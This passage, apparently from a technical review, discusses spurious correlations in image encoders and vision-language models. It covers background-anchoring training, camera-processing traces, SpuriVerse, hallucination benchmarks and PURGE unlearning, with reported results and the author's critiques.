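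$$a_o=\frac{\bar z}{\lVert\bar z\rVert},\qquad \bar z=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_0(o\text{ on }b_k)$$

The result $a_o$ is the object's anchor. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background. If a bird with the value 0.4 appears on four backgrounds with the values 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.3, the average embedding is $(0.4,\,0.05)$. In practice the average background isn't zero, but it is about the same for every object, so it doesn't help distinguish classes. The random variation around it shrinks in proportion to $1/K$.

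BAP then trains a copy of the encoder, $f$, to give the same object that anchor on any background $b$, by minimising

$$L=1-\cos\big(f(o\text{ on }b),\ a_o\big)$$

For Waterbirds, the researchers used 5,000 birds from the dataset's source collection, excluding those in the Waterbirds validation and test sets. They averaged over 10 backgrounds for each anchor, then trained on 5 backgrounds per bird.

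Averaging contributes less than expected from the theory. Worst-group accuracy was already 87.1% with one background per anchor, compared with 92.1% with 16. Most of the benefit seems to come from the second step, which makes the encoder produce the same output for the same bird on different backgrounds.

### Results on Waterbirds

After this training, Zaazou and Thomas kept the encoder fixed and trained a linear probe on Waterbirds images in which every bird had its usual background, the case in which reweighting fails. They also trained a control encoder on the same pasted images, using class labels and an ordinary classification loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

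| Encoder under the probe | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| Control | 71.4% | 76.8% |
| BAP | 91.8% | 92.7% |

The control's result shows that much of the improvement comes from showing the model birds on random backgrounds. The additional gain from BAP depends heavily on the starting model. Across four CLIP models of the same size but with different training data, the control ranged from 63.6% to 87.4%, while BAP stayed between 91.1% and 92.2%. BAP's advantage was 28 points with the DataComp model and 4 with OpenAI's.

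The control may do worse because a classifier can ignore the background even if the encoder still represents it. The new probe learns from images in which the background predicts the class perfectly, so it can use whatever background information remains. Zaazou and Thomas measured how far the average embedding of the same birds moved when the background changed, relative to the usual spread of the embeddings. For CLIP, the shift was 30.4 with the original encoder, 9.8 with the control and 2.2 with BAP. These results fit this explanation.

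The final classifier can also be trained directly on mixed backgrounds. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a small network to find the bird, using 287 pictures with roughly marked birds. They cut out each bird, filled the hole in the background and pasted the birds onto one another's backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures with an ordinary classification loss reached 92.2% worst-group accuracy, although the original data had no birds on unusual backgrounds. Filling the hole with the picture's average colour instead of a generated background lowered accuracy by only about 2 points.

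So BAP's special loss isn't necessary for a single task. Its advantage is that one encoder can serve several tasks, each with its own probe trained on biased data. When 5% of the training birds were on unusual backgrounds, BAP reached 92.1% with CLIP, about the same as reweighting, which needs no cut-out objects.

Zero-shot classification also improved, but by less. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 72.1% with CLIP and from 50.9% to 59.1% with SigLIP 2. In a separate zero-shot test, the trained CLIP encoder classified 94% of landbirds and 75% of waterbirds correctly, so the worst group must be one of the two waterbird groups. If the 72.1% and 75% figures come from the same training run, accuracy on waterbirds was about 72% on one background and 78% on the other. Most of the remaining errors would then have little to do with the background and could come from the wording of the prompts.

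### Natural photographs and random targets

BAP's training images, like those in Waterbirds, are cut-out birds pasted onto scenes, so the natural photographs in CounterAnimal are a harder test. In Zaazou and Thomas's swapped-background tests on two pairs of CounterAnimal birds, BAP raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the original encoders. SigLIP 2's zero-shot worst-group accuracy on bramblings and bulbuls rose from 36.3% to 56.7%, still only slightly better than random guessing.

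The researchers also cut about 80,000 vehicles out of COCO photographs, including cars, buses and boats but no trucks or motorbikes. They then trained a probe on natural photographs of cars on grass and trucks on water. When the backgrounds were swapped, BAP's worst-group accuracy was 30 points higher than the original CLIP encoder's. The BAP encoder had apparently learned to rely less on backgrounds for vehicles in general, including trucks, which were missing from its training images. The zero-shot gain on the same task was smaller, from 56.5% to 63.1%.

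Another experiment shows that a high Waterbirds score can be misleading. The researchers replaced the anchors with two random directions at right angles, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. The encoder still reached 90.2% on Waterbirds, but its worst-group accuracy on the two CounterAnimal pairs was 11.7% and 7.1%.

They attribute this collapse to the encoder forgetting what it had learned about other images. But an encoder that had forgotten everything should score about 50% on two classes, and average accuracy was only 23.1% and 14.7%. The test set contained all the photos with swapped backgrounds and a fifth of the photos with the usual backgrounds. If the two sets were originally the same size, a classifier that relied only on the background would get 17% right. The encoder could probably no longer tell the birds apart but could still distinguish backgrounds such as snow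 and grass. Training it to ignore pasted backgrounds did not make it ignore natural ones, and the original anchors were needed to preserve what it had learned about birds.

### What BAP requires and what it removes

BAP needs objects cut out of their pictures, by a person or a program, but the cut-outs can be few and fairly rough. With only 50 birds, each pasted onto at least 16 backgrounds, worst-group accuracy came within 3 points of the full result. Exact outlines gave 91.6%, outlines that were too wide 89.9%, and outlines that were too tight 90.5%. Rectangular boxes, which include some of the original background, gave 82.5%.

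The encoder also becomes much worse at recognising places. In a zero-shot test on 24 kinds of scene and building, CLIP's average accuracy fell from 89% to 27% after BAP training on birds. Accuracy on oceans dropped from 81% to 1%, and on classrooms from 93% to 0%. Accuracy on igloos, which look more like objects, fell less, from 93% to 81%. A developer who wants to search photographs for both birds and beaches would need to keep the original encoder as well. Fine-tuning the whole encoder on biased Waterbirds images after BAP sharply reduced worst-group accuracy, so the researchers recommend keeping the encoder fixed.

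BAP can only remove a spurious feature that occupies its own part of the picture. Zaazou and Thomas note that it would not work on CelebA, where the spurious feature is part of the person. They suggest using it against the marks that scanners leave in medical images, but this may not work. A scanner also affects the pixels of the organ itself, so pasting the organ onto another background would not remove those marks.

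### Camera traces

Ordinary cameras leave such marks too. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether 47 encoders represent how a photograph was taken and processed, such as the type of camera or the amount of JPEG compression. CLIP-type models were the most sensitive. For a large CLIP model, 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or other), compared with 53% for a supervised vision transformer.

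Masking most of the picture did not remove these traces. The researchers covered the central 95% of each photograph, leaving too little to recognise the object, but a linear classifier on the embeddings of CLIP-type models still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and more than 30% with some models. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. Cutting out an object would therefore probably not remove its camera traces, and BAP's anchors could preserve them, since every copy of the object comes from the same photograph.

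A camera trace becomes a spurious feature when photographers use different settings for different subjects. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in about 40 million LAION images with recorded camera settings, grouped by caption into 6,238 topics. Photographs with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than those about plots of land, and exposure times differed between the bird and kitchen topics.

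To test whether these correlations affect what a model learns, the researchers selected three sets of 6.4 million LAION images. One kept the natural link between topics and camera settings, another had a stronger link and the third a weaker one. They trained an encoder on each with CLIP's loss. They then tested it on pairs of photographs that show the same scene, one taken with a smartphone and the other with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the model had to find the other among photographs of different scenes. With $R$ for the share of correct answers, they measured the effect of the camera as

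$$\Delta=\lvert R_{\text{same}}-R_{\text{different}}\rvert$$

where the subscripts show whether the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. A model that ignored the camera would score zero. The stronger link consistently increased this effect, and the weaker link usually reduced it. The weaker link also gave the most accurate models on ImageNet. This is unusually direct evidence that CLIP training picks up a correlation in real web data, because the researchers changed the correlation while keeping the number of images and the loss the same. Selecting images by topic and camera also changed the mix of topics somewhat, so the comparison isn't perfect.

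Stojnić and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave each ImageNet class its own JPEG setting and trained ordinary classifiers. The more images were compressed with their class's setting, the more compression affected predictions. The classifiers also became more sensitive to resizing and represented the camera's manufacturer more clearly, although the researchers had linked neither to the classes. The classifiers seem to have learned to detect fine traces in the pixels in general.

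These repairs work on the whole image instead of separating an object from its surroundings. During training, developers can randomly blur images, change their colours and turn some of them grey. For a ResNet-50, this reduced the effect of JPEG compression on predictions from 2.7 to 1.4 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 78.2% to 77.3%. For a finished model, the researchers added a linear layer after the encoder and trained it against a classifier that predicted the compression setting. They could create the labels by recompressing images. The layer also reduced sensitivity to other traces, and ImageNet accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly across the released models they tested.

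The added layer often improved accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and a set of deliberately damaged images, with the largest gains for the most sensitive models, including CLIP-type models. It sometimes reduced accuracy for less sensitive models such as DINOv2. Training a ResNet-50 with blurring and colour changes raised its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 26.4% to 30.0%, but those sketches are black and white, so the gain could come from training on grey images rather than from a change in how the model treats camera traces.

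## Models that answer questions about images

Many people now use vision-language models by asking a chatbot about a picture. These models usually contain an image encoder, often from a CLIP-type model, so they may inherit that model's reliance on backgrounds. They also contain a language model, which has learned from text alone that bananas are yellow and that cows stand in fields.

### Two ways a familiar context can mislead

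LLaVA, an openly available family of such models, has a typical design. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of embeddings. A small network called a projector converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and the question as one sequence and generates an answer word by word.

A model that answers questions about images can fail in its image encoder or in its language model. The encoder may represent a cow on a beach poorly, which leaves the language model with little evidence of the cow. Or the language model may receive good evidence of the cow but still give the answer that usually fits the scene or the question.

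A simple probability model separates the two. Suppose someone asks about the colour of a green banana. With $v$ for the image and $q$ for the question, an ideal observer would calculate

$$\log\frac{P(\text{green}\mid v,q)}{P(\text{yellow}\mid v,q)}=\log\frac{p(v\mid\text{green})}{p(v\mid\text{yellow})}+\log\frac{P(\text{green}\mid q)}{P(\text{yellow}\mid q)}$$

The first term on the right is the evidence in the image, and the second is the expectation before seeing it. If the expectation favours yellow by 9 to 1 and the image favours green by 20 to 1, the probability of green is 69%. If the photograph is dark and favours green by only 3 to 1, the probability falls to 25%. Using expectations is generally sensible, but it causes errors on unusual objects, especially when the image is unclear.

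Researchers can tell the two failures apart by testing or changing one part of the model while leaving the other alone. *NoLan* (2026) examined pictures in which LLaVA-1.5 was wrong about which objects were present. The model's CLIP encoder, tested alone, usually identified correctly whether the object was there, which suggests that the language model caused the errors. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) replaced LLaVA-1.5's encoder. Accuracy on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, was 82.2% with a small CLIP encoder and 86.4% with a stronger SigLIP encoder, so the encoder matters too. The *NoLan* test provides little evidence about misleading backgrounds because it included questions about randomly chosen objects, which the scene often does nothing to suggest.

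### SpuriVerse: 124 spurious correlations from real errors

The early results for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 on CounterAnimal were hard to interpret, because both models missed so many animals even on the easy backgrounds. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's actual mistakes instead of choosing a spurious feature in advance. They built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, in four steps:

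- GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
- GPT-4o then examined these errors and attributed 1,717 of them to spurious features. Human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.
- For each case, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the spurious feature and one without. For a question about the weather, these might be a sunny street with and without an open umbrella. An image generator made ten pictures of each scene.
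- The researchers kept a case if the spurious feature lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points.

This left 124 kinds of spurious correlation. Each has the original image and the ten generated pictures with the spurious feature, which makes 1,364 questions in total. The last step was not very strict, since 30 points is only three pictures out of ten. If three models had guessed with a 50% chance of being right, about a third of the cases would have passed. 64% actually passed, so most of the correlations are probably real, but some may have passed by chance.

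In 37% of the 124 cases, the most prominent object in the scene misled the model. In another 33%, the misleading object was one that often appears with the wrong answer, such as ski poles carried by someone who is walking. A few cases, such as a mannequin mistaken for a person, fit the idea of a spurious feature less well.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table shows nine of them, along with their accuracy on ordinary questions drawn at random from the same four benchmarks:

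| Model | Original images | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
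| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 15.3% | 31.5% | 72.6% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The other six scored between 21.0% and 33.9% on the original images, so all 15 did worse there than random guessing. GPT-4o scored low because the researchers had chosen questions that it got wrong. The other models' scores are more informative because they show that many models make the same mistakes.

The generated pictures are a fairer test of models that were not used in the selection. On these pictures, o3 and o4-mini scored more than 30 points lower than on ordinary questions. Some of this gap may come from a difference in difficulty, because the ordinary questions are not the same ones. The matching pictures without the spurious feature would be a better control, but the comparison of 15 models does not include them.

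Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 25.0% but did not help the two open models tested. A prompt that warned about spurious features and asked the model to describe them first worked better, raising GPT-4o to 41.9%, Llama 3.2 11B from 35.5% to 50.0% and Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 37.9% to 51.6%. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by no more than about 2 points, so the models had not started rejecting every obvious answer.

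### What fine-tuning on SpuriVerse teaches

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the two open models on some kinds of spurious correlation and tested them on others. The table shows accuracy on original images of the unseen kinds and on ordinary questions:

| Training data | Llama, unseen kinds | Llama, ordinary | Qwen, unseen kinds | Qwen, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
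| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original images | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on spurious correlations that the models had not trained on. Each test covered only about 25 kinds of correlation, but an improvement of around 40 points is too large to be due to chance. The training also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. Mixing ordinary questions into the training data roughly halved this loss but also reduced the gain on spurious correlations.

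Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene, and that they had relied on spurious features to do well on ordinary questions. The models may also have learned a cruder rule of avoiding the most obvious answer, since every generated picture has a prominent feature that suggests a wrong one. This rule would work on unseen kinds too, but it would hurt performance on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

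### Objects that are not in the picture

In SpuriVerse, the context leads a model to choose the wrong option. Context can also lead a model to report an object that is not in the image, which researchers call object hallucination. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) tests this using pointwise mutual information, the measure Qu and Xie used for pairs of words, to find an absent object that often appears with the objects in each picture. For one baseball scene, this is a baseball cap, and the random absent object used for comparison is a statue. The models were accurate on the random objects but less accurate on the plausible ones. Since both kinds were absent, the difference suggests that the context caused the additional errors.

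*ReactBench* (2026) erases an object from a picture and sorts the resulting hallucinations by cause. A model may fill in a missing part of something visible, add an object that an activity normally needs, or add one that usually appears in the scene.

In *DO-Bench* (April 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues varied the image and the text separately. Each of their 124 generated scenes contains an unexpected object and lacks an expected one, which they had erased. To mislead the model through the text, they added a false claim to the question that the unexpected object was absent, with wording that ranged from "I suspect" to "I am certain". To strengthen the visual evidence, they cropped the image around that object.

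In four models of the InternVL2.5 family, cropping the image reduced errors at every level of pressure from a user's claim, and pressure increased errors at every crop. The two effects were roughly independent, which suggests that both parts of the model contribute to the errors. But because the pressure came from a user, its effect also reflects a tendency to agree with people. Cropping both enlarges the object and removes the misleading surroundings, so it does not separate difficulty perceiving the object from reliance on context.

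The three closed models had higher overall accuracy than the open models. GPT-5.2 scored 85.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 85.2% and Gemini 3 Flash 88.5%, while the best open model scored 74.4%. With a neutral question and a cropped picture, the closed models still missed 7% to 13% of the unexpected objects.

Models can also find a real object harder to recognise when the things that usually appear with it are missing. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared photographs of objects with typical and untypical companions. CLIP scored 9.5 points lower with untypical companions, and a version trained on LAION-2B scored 11.0 points lower. In generated scenes with up to five companions, some of which never appear with the main object in COCO, CLIP's gap grew as companions were added. LLaVA-OneVision, which answers in text, had smaller gaps that did not grow. Its scores use a different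 measure of accuracy, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that a language model makes this problem worse.

The language model's expectations explain some hallucinations better than others. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) asked yes-or-no questions about attributes such as colour and material, and analysed 10,791 cases in which the right answer was "no". The signal from the image predicted false "yes" answers better than the model's answer without an image did. For these questions, improving the encoder may help more than weakening the language model's expectations.

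### Unlearning the link between object and background

Developers can try to remove the association itself. Unlearning is training that makes a model lose something it has already learned. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), from August, introduces a method called PURGE that applies this to objects and their usual contexts. For boats, its most successful version would work as follows:

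- A language model suggests things that often appear with boats, such as water.
- An object detector scores each picture for water, and a threshold divides the pictures into those with and without it.
- Pictures of boats without water form the retain set, and pictures of water without boats form the forget set.
- Training on the question "Is there a boat in the image?" makes "yes" more likely for the retain set and less likely for the forget set.

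A second version makes the two sets by cutting objects out of their backgrounds, and a third sorts pictures by whether the model answers correctly. With $R$ for the retain set, $F$ for the forget set and $P_{\theta_0}$ for the original model's probabilities, the loss that worked best in most tests is

$$L=-\mathbb E_{x\in R}\log P_\theta(\text{yes}\mid x)+\frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_{x\in F}\log\big(1+r(x)^{\beta}\big),\qquad r(x)=\frac{P_\theta(\text{yes}\mid x)}{P_{\theta_0}(\text{yes}\mid x)}$$

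The force that lowers $\log P_\theta(\text{yes}\mid x)$ on a forget picture is

$$\frac{2\lambda\,r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}$$

At the start, $r=1$ and the force is $\lambda$. With $\beta=1$, the force drops to about $0.18\lambda$ once "yes" is a tenth as likely as it was at the start. A simpler loss, which minimises $\lambda\log P_\theta(\text{yes}\mid x)$, keeps the force at $\lambda$ and is more likely to damage other abilities.

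The image encoder stays fixed. PURGE trains small additions to the language model and, in two of the three models tested, the projector. The table shows results before and after:

| Test | LLaVA-1.6 7B | Qwen3-VL 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy, object and context | 32.0% → 60.1% | 46.3% → 62.8% | 47.5% → 59.2% |
| Share of objects in captions that are absent | 23.6% → 6.6% | 19.3% → 4.3% | 21.2% → 14.2% |
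| Accuracy on POPE, random objects | 67.2% → 98.1% | 79.1% → 99.6% | 79.9% → 91.6% |

In a separate test on pictures that showed an object's usual context without the object, the original model reported the object in 56% to 65% of pictures. Unlearning with the three versions of PURGE reduced this to between 12% and 23%.

Training only LLaVA's language model reduced the share of absent objects in its captions from 23.6% to 15.5%, and training the projector as well reduced it to 6.6%. Many of the hallucinations could therefore be fixed by making better use of what the encoder already supplied, without improving the encoder itself.

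The POPE scores probably overstate the benefit, because PURGE trains on the same kind of yes-or-no questions about COCO pictures that POPE uses. LLaVA-1.6's starting score of 67.2% is also surprisingly low, since *Beyond Language Priors* reports 82.2% for the older LLaVA-1.5 with a weakened encoder.

The choice of training pictures could also create a new spurious correlation in the opposite direction. Every retain picture has a boat and no water, and every forget picture has water and no boat, so a model could fit both sets by learning that water means "no boat". Scores improved on the worst-group test, which includes boats on water, so the models did not reverse the correlation completely. Adding some pictures of boats on water to the retain set would be a sensible precaution.

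PURGE seems to cause few new mistakes of the kind it targets. On MM-SpuBench, which asks which feature best identifies an object, it corrected 464 of LLaVA's 2,400 answers and made 18 correct answers wrong. The resulting accuracy of 78.3% conflicts with the 71.9% the paper reports elsewhere for the same method. The paper counts new mistakes only on tests of hallucination and spurious features, so a drop in accuracy on general questions, like the one in SpuriVerse, would not show up.

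### When the picture contradicts expectations

The language model's influence is easiest to isolate when the picture stays the same and only the words change. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) gives selected examples of this. In one, a model had to complete a caption about a girl smelling a mushroom that a woman was holding. It answered "nose" after the phrase "holding up to her" and "face" after "holding in front of her".

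*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) measured the effect with pictures of objects in unusual colours. When the picture was clear, six models gave the colour shown 64% to 79% of the time. The probability of the right answer was 4 to 9 points lower when the question named an object that has a usual colour than when it did not name the object. In five of the six models, the pull of the expected colour grew as the picture became less clear, as the probability model predicts.

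Models can also rely on the image when they should use prior knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. When asked what colour the object was in the picture, the models were right at least 86% of the time. When asked what colour the object usually is, they were right only 18% to 56% of the time, because they often gave the colour in the picture.

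To find out how the models select an answer, the researchers ran both questions on the same picture and copied the output of one attention head (a unit that moves information between parts of the input) at a time from one run to the other. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads had a strong effect. When the researchers switched off the heads that promoted remembered colours, 68% to 96% of the answers about usual colours changed to the colour in the picture, but at most 7.5% of the answers about the picture changed. The models apparently answer from the picture by default and need these heads to answer from memory. The analysis covers only cases in which a model had answered both questions correctly, so it does not show that the same heads cause mistakes about what is in a picture.

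Colour is a fairly easy case compared with counting. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* reports an average accuracy of 17% on counting tests that used altered versions of familiar things, such as an Adidas-like logo with four stripes. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in 15% of altered pictures, and in 27% when it could compare them with the originals. It did much better at judging whether an object was present, scoring 58% without the originals and 65% with them. The models tested date from 2025, and counting is also hard for reasons unrelated to expectations.

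Slightly newer models give mixed results. *V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, January 2026) tested 12 models on pictures that contradict common sense. With a neutral multiple-choice question, Gemini 3 Flash scored 92.1%, GPT-5.1 77.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 66.2%. When they had to answer in their own words, their scores fell to 80.5%, 68.5% and 62.3%. *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) used harder pictures, such as a hand with six fingers. On these visual anomalies, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 44%, while people scored 87%. Developers have since released stronger models.

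Longer reasoning does not reliably fix the problem. Prompting Gemini 2.5 Pro to think step by step only raised its accuracy on the anomalies from 40.4% to 40.7%. *Seeing vs. Believing* (2026) found that open models trained to reason made fewer errors based on what is statistically common, but more often rejected a correct observation on the grounds that the scene was impossible.

Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, argue that the language model is the main problem. One of their examples, from the test set *CDH-Bench* (2026), is a picture of a chair floating in the air. About seven out of eight sampled answers put the chair on the floor, and the rest were correct. Across the test set, the chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight was 15 to 22 percentage points higher than the chance of a single answer being correct. Ling and colleagues conclude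 from this that the models had perceived the evidence. The result supports that conclusion only weakly, because a model that guessed correctly one time in eight would be right at least once in eight attempts 66% of the time.

Their fix gives better evidence because it uses no pictures. They first ask the model questions without an image to find its strong expectations, for example that strawberries are red. They write descriptions of scenes that break these expectations, along with questions about the scenes, and train the language model to follow the descriptions. For Qwen3-VL 8B, average accuracy on three sets of unusual pictures rose from 66.8% to 80.4%, and the share of answers that followed the expectation fell from 31.5% to 18.2%. A version of the model with four times as many parameters but without this training reached only 71.3% accuracy.

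The training used only text, so the improvement must come from how the language model uses the evidence it receives. The model could have learned to prefer unusual answers, as in the fine-tuning on SpuriVerse, but Ling and colleagues report that it kept its general abilities.
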